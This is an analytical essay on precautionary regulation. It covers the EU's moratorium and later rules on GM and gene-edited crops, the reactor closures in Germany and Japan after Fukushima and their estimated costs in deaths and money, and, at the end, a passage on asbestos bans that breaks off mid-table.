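The EU adopted those rules in September 2003. Companies had to label food made from GM crops even if processing had removed all the modified DNA, as in refined oil. They also had to pass records along the supply chain. Food needed no label if accidental GM traces made up no more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed were also exempt, although feed is the main use of GM crops in Europe. A law on environmental liability followed in April 2004.

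Approvals resumed a few weeks later, on 19 May 2004, when the Commission approved a Bt sweetcorn from Syngenta, a Swiss company, for use as food. Scott reports in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that national officials and then ministers had failed to reach a decision. Governments were nearly as divided as in 1999, but the Commission was now willing to use its power to decide when they could not.

This was a better outcome than many temporary restrictions achieve, because governments had stated what they wanted, obtained it in about five years and let imports start again. But in June 2005, environment ministers rejected a Commission proposal to lift national bans on planting (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *Environment Council*, 2005).

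### The trade dispute

The United States, Canada and Argentina, all big exporters of GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU's lawyers denied that a moratorium had existed. In 2006 a WTO panel found that one had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delays" in breach of trade rules, according to the US Trade Representative's summary, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel also found that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

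Both sides could find something to like in the ruling. The Oakland Institute, a think tank critical of GM crops, stressed that the panel had faulted Europe for failing to apply its own rules properly, not for having strict rules or rejecting a product. In the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the panel also declined to decide the largest question, whether the precautionary principle was a general rule of international law, and called the principle's legal status "unsettled".

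The ruling had little practical effect because the EU had restarted approvals two years before. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that the EU had decided ten applications since the complaint. A trade tribunal also can't make supermarkets stock a product, even if it can order governments to process the application. The panel imposed no sanctions, and GM foods were still hard to find in European shops four years later, according to Lieberman and Zito's *Contested frames*.

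### The 2015 opt-out

The EU went on to approve many GM crops for import but almost none for planting. The American company Pioneer applied in 2001 for permission to grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507. In 2013 an EU court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. When ministers voted on it in February 2014, nineteen countries opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained. Under the weighted voting rules, nineteen were too few to reject it. The Commission was then supposed to approve the crop, but it didn't.

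A directive adopted in 2015 tried to break the deadlock by letting each government ban the planting of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Seventeen countries, and regions of two others, introduced such bans within months. These bans were more honest than the earlier ones, because governments with political or economic objections no longer had to present them as scientific.

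Countries with an opt-out kept blocking crops that others wanted to grow, although supporters of the opt-out had hoped they would stop. Since 1998 the EU has approved only one new GM crop for planting, a potato for industrial starch in 2010, and a court annulled that approval in 2013. In 2018 farmers in Spain and Portugal planted about 120,000 hectares of an older Bt maize, while American farmers planted about 75 million hectares of GM crops.

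### Gene editing and the 2026 law

Lawmakers had not foreseen gene editing when they adopted the 2001 directive. Tools such as CRISPR, which scientists first described in 2012, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. The directive exempted plants made by an older method, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to produce random mutations. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption did not cover newer methods. Plants with a single small, deliberate edit therefore had to go through the full GM procedure, even though plants with many random mutations remained exempt.

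Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, who favour looser rules, write in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that GM approval requires field trials and years of study, and often adds tens of millions of euros to development costs. Only large companies can easily pay such sums, so the expense should also worry opponents of corporate farming.

On 17 June 2026, the EU adopted a separate law for gene-edited plants, the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). It creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the number and size of the changes. These plants are exempt from the GM rules once officials verify that they qualify. Category 2 covers plants with more complex edits, which remain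 under the GM rules, as do crops containing genes from species that could not breed with the plant. The law also excludes plants from category 1 if their developers intended them to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide, the two traits that dominated the 1990s dispute.

The law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old rules. Slovakia has sued in the Court of Justice to overturn the law, and a group led by a German organic plant-breeding association has brought a separate case against it (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). Neither case had led to a ruling by early December 2026. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an organic farmers' association, wants Austria, which voted against the law, to support Slovakia, arguing that the law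 violates the precautionary principle and restricts consumers' freedom to choose.

The dispute over choice is mainly about labels. Food from category 1 plants will not need a label, and ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's GM-free food sector, criticizes the law for also dropping the tracing requirements. The EU replies that no laboratory test can distinguish some of these edits from natural mutations. This makes it very hard to enforce a label by testing food, but it is a weaker argument against keeping records, since inspectors already verify labels such as "organic" largely through paperwork.

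The EU took eight years to revise a rule that its own Commission had judged unfit for many gene-edited plants by 2021, and ten years will have passed before the revision applies. The GM regime therefore scores poorly on the ability to correct mistakes, even though its approvals last only ten years.

### What the halt cost

The best-known estimate of how GM crops affect farmers is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, which pooled 147 studies comparing GM with conventional soybeans, maize or cotton. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22 per cent, cut pesticide use by 37 per cent and increased profits by 68 per cent. Insect-resistant crops did much better than herbicide-tolerant ones, which did not significantly reduce pesticide use. Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones.

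Critics reply that farmers who adopt new seed early may be better farmers anyway, which would inflate the comparison. They also point to national statistics, in which the National Academies found no sign in 2016 that GM crops had sped up the growth of American yields. But national trends have many causes, so a real benefit could be hard to see in them. Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender (2023) addressed this by comparing changes in yields across crops, countries and years, according to when GM seed became available. They too found gains, especially in poor countries, and estimated that bans on planting had limited the worldwide benefit to a third of its potential.

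The 22 per cent figure is not a good estimate of what European farmers lost, because they grow little cotton or soya and already control pests well. Spain offers a closer comparison. Manuel Gómez-Barbero and colleagues (2008) surveyed about 400 maize growers there over three seasons. Bt maize yielded about 12 per cent more in Zaragoza, where stem-boring caterpillars are a serious pest, but brought no significant gain in two other provinces.

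The halt may also have raised greenhouse gas emissions. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) calculated that if European farmers used GM varieties of five crops as widely as American farmers do, emissions would fall by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, equal to 7.5 per cent of the EU's agricultural emissions. Most of the reduction would come from clearing less forest and grassland for farming outside Europe, because European yields would be higher.

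That last step is the weakest, because higher yields can lower prices and encourage people to consume more, and nobody can observe the forest that European maize would have saved. The estimate also assumes yield gains like those in the earlier meta-analysis, so the same objections apply. Finally, it assumes that European farmers would have planted GM crops on an American scale, which supermarkets and shoppers would probably have prevented even without the moratorium. The estimate is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the harm the halt itself caused.

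Research in Europe shrank. Devos and colleagues report that the number of field trials fell by 76 per cent between 1998 and 2001 and that some companies moved their research elsewhere. A Commission survey described in Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* (2003) found a drop of about 80 per cent in GM research projects since 1998 and gave the moratorium as one of the main reasons. The decline continued after approvals resumed. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. These figures don't isolate the effect of the halt, because activists were also destroying trials and food companies were refusing the products. But a company had little reason to spend years testing a crop that it could neither license nor sell. The research that never took place may well be Europe's largest loss, and nobody has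 a reliable estimate of its value.

American industry groups estimated their lost exports at about $300 million a year. They had an interest in a high figure, and farmers in other countries sold Europe conventional maize instead, gaining much of what the Americans lost.

### Effects in Africa

The most serious charge against Europe is that its example kept useful crops from poorer farmers. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the United States told the WTO panel that the moratorium had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European governments, aid agencies and campaign groups had steered African governments towards strict rules.

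Some episodes support Paarlberg. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage in 2002, partly because officials feared losing exports to Europe. Kenya banned GM imports in 2012 after a French team reported tumours in rats that had eaten GM maize. The journal retracted the paper a year later, but Kenya kept the ban until 2022.

Justus Wesseler and colleagues (2017) modelled the effects of delaying approval of a genetically modified cowpea that resists a common caterpillar in Nigeria, where cowpeas are an important source of protein. They estimated that each year of delay cost the country $33 million to $46 million and led to between 100 and 3,000 additional deaths. The range for deaths is wide because the link between a better harvest and fewer deaths from malnutrition is uncertain.

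Critics answer that African governments made their own decisions for their own reasons. The EU argued before the panel that every country had a right to assess GM products carefully before approving them. South Africa has grown GM crops since the late 1990s regardless of European policy, and Nigeria approved GM cowpea in 2019. The technology has also sometimes disappointed farmers. Burkina Faso adopted Bt cotton in 2008 and its harvests grew, but the fibres were shorter and sold for less, so its cotton companies abandoned the crop. Europe's influence was probably real in Zambia and Kenya, but no study has shown how much of Africa's slow adoption it explains. An estimate of net harm that counts only European farmers and shoppers still omits Africans, who had the most to lose.

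### What shoppers gained

European shoppers had sensible reasons to refuse the first GM foods. Herbicide tolerance and insect resistance helped farmers and seed companies, but the GM soya in a biscuit tasted the same as conventional soya and cost almost the same. Someone who gains nothing from a product has little reason to accept even a small, uncertain risk from it. Many shoppers had bought the labelled GM tomato purée, which was cheaper.

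Distrust was reasonable too. British ministers had been wrong about the safety of beef, and French officials had allowed blood contaminated with HIV to reach patients in the 1980s. Weeks before the June 1999 declaration, Belgians learned that dioxin, a toxic pollutant, had entered their animal feed and that officials had kept quiet about it. These failures gave people reason to doubt the institutions vouching for GM crops, though they were not evidence against the crops themselves. The moratorium gave the EU time to set up the European Food Safety Authority, which has assessed the risks of GM crops since 2003. The rules that emerged were clearly more legitimate than the 1997 approval, which the Commission had pushed through with one government in favour.

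Labelling was the most popular result, and for conventional GM foods it has lasted more than twenty years. It lets people avoid these foods for religious or environmental reasons as well as out of concern for safety. But food companies changed their recipes rather than print "genetically modified" on a packet, so shoppers who would happily have bought a cheaper GM product rarely had the option.

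## How Germany and Japan closed reactors after Fukushima, and what replaced them

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the sea wall of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The water knocked out the generators that powered the cooling pumps, and the fuel in three reactors melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Fourteen months later, no reactor in Japan was running, and Germany had permanently closed eight of its seventeen.

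European governments had blocked GM crops before many farmers depended on them, but reactors supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity and almost a third of Japan's. Because a power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, other power stations had to make up the loss at once, and most of those available burned coal or gas. Economists have since tried to estimate how many deaths the substitutes caused and whether the closures prevented enough harm to justify those deaths.

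### Germany's two U-turns

Germans had been protesting at reactor sites since the 1970s, and opposition grew after fallout from Chernobyl reached the country in 1986. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens under Gerhard Schröder took office in 1998 and negotiated a phase-out with the electricity companies in 2000. Parliament wrote the agreement into law in 2002. Each reactor could generate a fixed amount of additional electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years, and then had to close. Companies could transfer these allowances between reactors. The law set no closing dates, but at normal output the last reactor would have shut around 2022.

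The first reversal came in autumn 2010, when Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition, elected in 2009, extended the reactors' lives by eight to fourteen years. This moved the end of nuclear power into the 2030s. The coalition also taxed nuclear fuel. The Social Democrats and Greens opposed the extension, which took effect in mid-December, and promised to undo it.

Merkel suspended the extension three days after the tsunami. The next day the government ordered the seven oldest reactors offline for three months of safety checks. An eighth, at Krümmel, was already offline because of technical faults. An estimated 250,000 people joined anti-nuclear protests in the following weeks (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020, *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*). On 27 March, Merkel's party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for nearly sixty years, and the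 Greens took over the state government. On 30 June, eight months after approving the extension, the federal parliament reversed policy a second time, voting by 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors closed and to shut the other nine by fixed dates between 2015 and 2022.

The government had asked two panels for advice. Its Reactor Safety Commission, made up of technical experts, found that German reactors had better flood defences and more secure power supplies than Fukushima Daiichi, although some of the oldest might not withstand an aircraft crash. An ethics commission of academics, politicians and church leaders recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, partly because nobody could know in advance how severe the consequences of an accident could be. The safety commission's findings gave some reason to close the oldest reactors first but little reason to hurry. Fukushima did show that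 a rich country with skilled engineers could fail to prepare for a foreseeable disaster, which was relevant to Germany too.

Germany kept to the fixed dates for all but the last three reactors. Three reactors closed between 2015 and 2019, and three more at the end of 2021. The last three were due to close at the end of 2022, but Chancellor Olaf Scholz let them run through the winter because Russia had cut its gas deliveries after invading Ukraine. They shut down on 15 April 2023.

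### Why taxpayers owed the companies €2.4 billion

The reactors' owners went to court. A court in the state of Hesse ruled in 2013 that the order to close the Biblis plant for three months had been unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner, RWE, a proper hearing. In the larger case, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in December 2016 that parliament was entitled to end nuclear power and did not have to compensate the owners for cancelling the extra operating years it had granted in 2010.

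The court did find two violations of the companies' property rights. Because the 2011 law set fixed dates, RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall could no longer use all the production allowances they had received in 2002. Companies had also spent money on their reactors between December 2010 and March 2011 because they trusted the extension. Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the court found it inadequate in 2020. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, of which €1.43 billion went to Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE. In return, Vattenfall dropped a separate claim before an international tribunal in Washington.

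Germany therefore had to compensate the companies because of how it changed course, not because it left nuclear power. The companies could have gone on using or transferring their allowances if parliament had simply reinstated the 2002 law. If parliament had never passed the extension, nobody would have invested because of it.

The four companies that owned the reactors also saw some gains from the closures, because they had large fleets of coal and gas plants. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that annual operating profits rose by about $0.4 billion at plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal, and by $0.3 billion at those burning hard coal, but fell by $1.6 billion at nuclear plants.

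### How Japan shut its whole fleet

Japan's reactor shutdown, like the EU's halt on GM crops, was a moratorium in practice but not in law. Operators had to stop each reactor for inspection roughly every thirteen months, and after the accident the government demanded new safety tests before a restart. By custom, operators also sought the consent of the local governor, and many governors withheld it. The reactors therefore stopped one by one and stayed off. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) reports that 37 of Japan's 54 reactors were operating at the time of the accident and none was by May 2012. Two at the Oi plant ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and then none ran until August 2015.

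Japan also replaced its regulator. The old safety agency had belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was responsible for promoting nuclear power. In 2012 a parliamentary inquiry called the accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). That September Japan opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission outside the ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent. In 2013 the authority issued stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power, which applied to both existing and new reactors.

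The authority judges each reactor separately, considering the site as well as the machinery. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building. Elsewhere, operators have spent years on safety upgrades, as Proctor (2026) describes in *Reactor Restart Rekindling Japan's Nuclear Renaissance*. Some decided the work would cost too much. Utilities have given up on 21 of the 54 reactors, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants.

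By October 2026, operators had restarted 15 reactors, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). The fifteenth was Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. Its restart returned TEPCO to nuclear generation after nearly fifteen years. Paraskova (2026) reported in *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* that TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor there in late November after finding a construction problem. Delays at several reactors and a data scandal had already slowed the government's nuclear plans by September, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken*.

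The count of 15 also overstates how many reactors are running at any time. According to Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection*, Genkai 3 was off from 30 June to 27 October for a regular inspection, and the neighbouring reactor was due to stop for its own in mid-November.

Japan's halt was more drastic than Germany's at first but easier to correct. The new authority assessed each reactor and could let the safe ones restart. But it worked slowly, so reactors that eventually passed stood idle for years along with those that failed. Germany kept its nine newer reactors running but made no provision for reopening the eight it had closed, even if later evidence showed they were safe.

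### How economists estimated what replaced Germany's reactors

Germany's electricity totals from before and after 2011 are not enough to show what replaced its closed reactors. Between 2010 and 2017, renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52 to 113 gigawatts, while output from coal plants hardly changed. Net electricity exports rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year. Wind and solar appear from these figures to have replaced the reactors, but coal output might have fallen steeply if the reactors had stayed open. Jarvis and colleagues tested this possibility.

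They began by training a computer model to predict how much electricity each power plant would generate each hour. The inputs included the weather, the plant's fuel costs, the capacity of cheaper plants, and the demand that wind and solar did not meet. The three economists had many of these inputs for 2010 to 2017, but hourly output from individual plants only from 2015. They therefore trained the model on about 4.5 million observations from the later years and used it to estimate each plant's output in the earlier ones. They treated each border crossing as another power plant, with imports as its output.

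The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past observations with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a plant is cheaper to run than the last one needed to meet demand. The method suits electricity markets because a plant's output depends on combinations of conditions that are hard to capture in a single equation.

The economists tested the model on data they had held back. It explained 61 per cent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 per cent in their annual averages. Its yearly totals are therefore fairly reliable, but it is a poor guide to what any one plant would have produced in a given hour.

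They then ran the model twice, first with actual conditions and then assuming that the closed reactors had kept running at an average of 80 per cent of capacity. In the second run, they subtracted those reactors' electricity from the demand that other plants had to meet. The difference between the runs is the estimated effect of the closures. The 80 per cent figure looks high for Krümmel, which had long been out of service, but it puts Germany's total nuclear output at about 140 TWh a year, close to its actual output in 2010.

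By this estimate, the closures cut nuclear output by an average of 53 TWh a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 TWh more than they otherwise would have, and gas plants 8.3 TWh more. Net imports were 10.2 TWh higher, mostly because Germany exported less.

Finally, to calculate deaths, the economists multiplied their estimate of the extra fuel each plant had burned by the plant's reported emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles. They took the harm per tonne from an earlier study of about 400 large coal plants in Europe, matching each German plant to the nearest one in that study. This gave an estimate of about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

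As a check, they also estimated the deaths using readings from air-quality monitors near the plants. This gave a cost of $4.3 billion a year, compared with $8.7 billion from the first method. The economists call the two results "remarkably consistent", but the second is only about half the first. The second estimate is probably too low, because it counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, and pollution from tall chimneys travels much further.

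### Why $12 billion became €3 billion to €8 billion

In the first version of the paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. In the published article, which has the same title, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) give a range of €3 billion to €8 billion. The lead author's dissertation, *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2020), includes an intermediate version that shows most of the changes.

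| Yearly average | Working paper | Dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 2010–2017 | 2010–2019 |
| Additional deaths from air pollution | 1,100 | 700 |
| Value placed on preventing one death | $7.9 million | €2.56 million |
| Cost of those deaths | $8.7 billion | €1.8 billion |
| Cost of illness | $0.2 billion | €0.1 billion |
| Climate damage | $1.8 billion | Left out |
| Extra cost of producing electricity | $1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |
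| Saving on nuclear accidents and waste | $0.2 billion | €0.2 billion |
| Total | $12.2 billion | €3.0 billion |

Most of the fall comes from placing a lower value on preventing a death. Economists derive such values from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying, and the results vary widely. The working paper tested a value of $3 million, which reduced the total from $12.2 billion to $6.4 billion. Leaving out climate damage removes another $1.8 billion, and counting 400 fewer deaths at $3 million each removes $1.2 billion. That leaves $3.4 billion, or roughly €3 billion.

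The estimated number of deaths probably fell because the dissertation's main analysis assumes that the closures led Germany to build more wind and solar power, which displaced some coal. The dissertation's total cost ranged from €1.4 billion to €8.7 billion depending on the assumptions, and the value assigned to a life made the largest difference. The published range seems to reflect the same choices. Jarvis left the old $12 billion figure in the dissertation's conclusion, but it has been superseded.

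Climate damage was left out because the EU caps the total carbon emissions of its power stations and heavy industry. If German coal plants emit more, they use up permits that someone else would have used, so total emissions stay the same. This argument is only partly convincing, because permits far exceeded emissions for much of the 2010s and the EU has since begun cancelling part of the surplus. So some of the 23 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that Jarvis estimated Germany added each year were probably a real increase.

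*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases by keeping its reactors. That is nearly 500 deaths a year over about twelve years. The paper calls the policy misguided. Its death toll is similar in size to the one estimated by Jarvis and his co-authors, but lower.

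These figures compare the closures with a Germany that kept its reactors running throughout, roughly as the 2010 extension would have allowed. Under the 2002 law, however, several of the oldest reactors would have used up their allowances within a few years. Compared with that timetable, the 2011 decision cost considerably less, and most of the cost fell in the first few years. The estimates are therefore better evidence on whether it was wise to phase out nuclear power before coal than on the June 2011 vote.

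### Higher bills and colder homes in Japan

Japan replaced its nuclear power mainly by burning imported fuel. According to Neidell and colleagues, fossil fuels' share of electricity generation rose from 62 to 88 per cent in four years. The economy ministry put the average cost of replacing nuclear power at 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65 per cent of national income.

Each region had a single electricity company, which needed the ministry's approval to raise household prices. Companies that had relied on reactors generally requested larger increases, though the price of replacement fuel also affected how much they requested.

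| Region | Nuclear share, 2010 | Main replacement by 2014 (change in share) | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | Coal and oil, 20 points each | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | Gas, 26 points | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | Gas, 23 points | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | Gas, 6 points | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | No reactors to replace | 14% |

Neidell and his co-authors used these differences to test whether higher electricity prices caused deaths. They studied 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. They first compared household spending on electricity with prices, and found that a 10 per cent price rise cut consumption by about 3 per cent two months later, after people had seen their bills. The response was clearer in winter. Most Japanese homes outside the north rely on electricity for heating, so households that cut their electricity use in winter often have colder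 homes.

In the second step, they compared monthly death rates with the number of hours at each temperature. Deaths rose when it was very cold, as other researchers have found elsewhere, and the link between freezing weather and deaths was stronger after electricity prices rose. The extra deaths came from heart and circulatory disease, which fits the explanation, since cold narrows the blood vessels and thickens the blood. The result held when the economists left out the northern cities, where many people heat with kerosene or gas.

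Researchers concluded that higher electricity prices caused 1,280 deaths in 21 Japanese cities between 2011 and 2014. These cities contain 28 per cent of Japan's population, and extending the estimate to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi wrote in the abstract of their paper's first version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), that the halt in nuclear production had "contributed to more deaths than the accident itself". When they revised the paper in 2021, they removed this claim from the abstract and the precautionary principle from the title. They also cut a statement in the introduction that ending nuclear production did "more harm than good". The change is smaller than it looks, because the body of the paper still compares the death tolls.

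That comparison depends on the national estimate of 4,500 deaths. The paper's toll for the accident is 1,232 deaths that local authorities linked to the evacuation, plus about 130 that researchers expect from radiation over the coming decades. Together these exceed the 1,280 deaths in the cities that the economists studied. Only the national estimate is clearly larger, and the economists reached it by assuming that people in small towns and villages have the same winters and react to prices in the same way as people in those cities.

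The estimate may also attribute too much of the price rise to the halt. Electricity prices rose 14 per cent even in Okinawa, which had no reactors, because oil was expensive at the time. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution and any caused by campaigns urging people to save electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found in a separate study that these campaigns raised deaths in hot weather.

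A more basic objection is that the halt should be judged by whether it prevented more harm from future accidents than it caused through higher prices and pollution. Comparing its toll with the accident's doesn't settle this, because closing reactors in Hokkaido could not undo deaths from the evacuation of Fukushima. The number of people who died in 2011 is only indirect evidence about the risk of future accidents. Neidell and his co-authors showed convincingly that the halt harmed people, but judging the decision also requires an estimate of the risk it removed.

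### How likely would an accident have to be?

The German figures allow a simple version of that calculation. If closing the reactors costs a certain amount each year, and an accident would cause a certain amount of damage, closure pays for itself when

yearly chance of an accident × damage from one accident ≥ yearly cost of closure.

The dissertation puts the cost of closure at €3 billion. For the damage from an accident, Jarvis used the top of the Japan Center for Economic Research's range for the cost of Fukushima over forty years, which was $750 billion, or about €640 billion. Dividing the cost of closure by the damage gives 0.47 per cent, so closure would have broken even if the reactors had a yearly chance of about 1 in 210 of causing another Fukushima. At the upper published closure cost of €8 billion, the chance would have to be 1 in 80.

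The actual risk was probably much lower. Jarvis cites an analysis of past accidents by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, who estimated a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. That is about 0.5 to 1.2 per cent a year for all the world's reactors, of which Germany had less than 4 per cent. If Germany's reactors were as risky as the average, the yearly chance of such an accident there was at most about 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,200, and possibly as low as 1 in 5,400.

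By this calculation, the risk of an accident would have had to be 10 to 25 times as high to justify closures costing €3 billion a year. The closures would also have been justified if an accident would do 10 to 25 times as much damage as the highest estimate for Fukushima. That would be €6.5 trillion to €16 trillion, or about two to five years of Germany's economic output.

By the same calculation, the costs and benefits of closure were much closer in Japan. Replacing nuclear power cost 3.1 trillion yen a year, and the research centre estimated the damage from an accident at 35 trillion to 80 trillion yen. Closure would therefore save money if the yearly chance of an accident exceeded about 4 to 9 per cent, depending on the damage. Japan had suffered one such accident in 45 years of commercial nuclear power, or about 2 per cent a year. The true rate can't be estimated reliably from a single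 event, but in 2011 Japan also had good reason to distrust both its regulator and its assumptions about earthquakes. A halt while a new regulator checked the most exposed sites was therefore far easier to defend than permanent closure in Germany. The case for the halt weakened as the years passed and reactors on safer sites stayed shut.

### The case for closing them anyway

Defenders of the German decision can reply that averages are the wrong way to judge a catastrophe. An accident like Fukushima in densely populated Germany might have left a large city empty for decades, and people reasonably buy insurance that costs more than their average loss to avoid ruin. The ethics commission made this kind of argument. It is a fair point, but it would have to justify a very large premium, and homeowners do not usually pay ten times their expected losses for fire insurance. The alternative to the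 reactors also involved several hundred deaths every year.

The accident probability is more open to challenge. Nobody can measure a risk of 1 in 2,200 from a few decades of experience, and the industry's own estimates had left TEPCO unprepared for the tsunami. If the true risk in Germany was ten times the estimate, closure roughly broke even at the lower cost figure. Jarvis and colleagues think the estimate is more likely too high, because German reactors were almost certainly safer than the world average.

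Others argue that renewables filled the gap. After 2011 the government raised its 2020 target for renewables' share of electricity from 30 to 35 per cent, and the growth in wind and solar power eventually exceeded the lost nuclear output. Jarvis tested this argument by assuming that the closures had prompted as much as 60 TWh a year of extra renewable power by 2020. In that scenario the closures caused little additional pollution by the end of the decade, but their total cost stayed near €3 billion a year because the extra wind and solar plants were expensive to build. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) likewise reports that coal and imports filled most of the gap, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

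This leaves out a possible benefit to other countries. German demand helped manufacturers make solar panels more cheaply, and the closures may have added to that demand. But Germany had introduced its main solar subsidies in 2000, so the closures can account for only a small part of the fall in cost.

Critics of the coal industry argue that the deaths resulted from Germany's decision to keep its coal plants, which the government could have closed before the reactors. It did not legislate an end to coal until 2020, and then set the deadline at 2038, sixteen years after the one for nuclear power. The argument has some merit as a matter of blame, but it does not change the estimate, because while coal plants remained on the grid, each reactor that stayed open would have allowed some of them to run less. It suggests that the mistake was the order of the two phase-outs, and that closing reactors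 would have done far less harm in a country that had already given up coal.

The gas crisis counts against the closures, but the main cost studies leave it out because their data stop in 2019. Germany shut three reactors at the end of 2021, just before Russia invaded Ukraine. At the time, Germany bought 55 per cent of its gas and more than half its hard coal from Russia, according to Deschenes. Keeping the reactors open would have reduced the amount of gas that power stations burned in a year of record prices, though it could not have replaced the gas that heated homes and supplied factories.

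Finally, the public wanted the closures, with 81 per cent of Germans supporting the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and his co-authors suggest that people overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident because everyone would know its cause, whereas no doctor can attribute a particular death to a particular coal plant. This is plausible, but voters may also object to a risk for reasons other than expected deaths, such as the fear of losing their home region. A government that ignored four-fifths of the population would have had a legitimacy problem. Still, support for the phase-out does not show that people would have accepted 700 deaths a year as a result, and few politicians told them about the trade-off.

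Public opinion later changed. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, as the last three reactors closed, 59 per cent of Germans called the decision wrong and 34 per cent called it right. By then, engineers had begun to dismantle most of the reactors that closed in 2011.

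## Why asbestos bans came decades after the warnings

Germany ordered reactors offline within days of the Fukushima accident, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, a century after a factory inspector reported that the dust was injuring workers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still counts around 5,000 asbestos deaths a year in *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

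Manufacturers caused some of the delay by hiding evidence and defending weak limits. But asbestos diseases also take decades to appear, so a government that waits to see harm from current use will act late.

### How asbestos causes disease

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, flexible fibres. It doesn't burn, it resists most chemicals, and manufacturers could weave it into cloth or mix it into cement. Mining of white asbestos (chrysotile) began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years companies had developed more than 100 asbestos products. Other mines later supplied blue (crocidolite) and brown (amosite) asbestos. Builders and engineers came to rely on asbestos for boiler insulation, roofing, water pipes and brake linings.

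Some of these uses saved lives. One writer claimed in 1919 that asbestos could have prevented 95 per cent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s.

Asbestos fibres are dangerous because they keep splitting into finer ones. A strand as thick as a human hair contains about two million smaller fibres, and people breathe the finest deep into their lungs. Immune cells can't break down the long fibres, and the resulting inflammation causes lung scarring called asbestosis. Asbestos also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year.

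Asbestosis and lung cancer generally follow ten or more years of exposure, but a few months can be enough to cause mesothelioma. Lung cancer appears after 20 to 25 years on average, and mesothelioma after about 40. Gee and Greenberg describe a surgeon who trained between 1966 and 1973 at a London hospital where damaged pipe insulation had left blue asbestos dust in the tunnels. He died of mesothelioma at 47.

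### Why latency hides the harm of current use

A hypothetical country starts using asbestos in 1940 and uses the same amount every year. Each year's use kills 100 people, all exactly 40 years later.

| Ban at the start of | Deaths so far | Deaths still to come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1980 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1990 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 2000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

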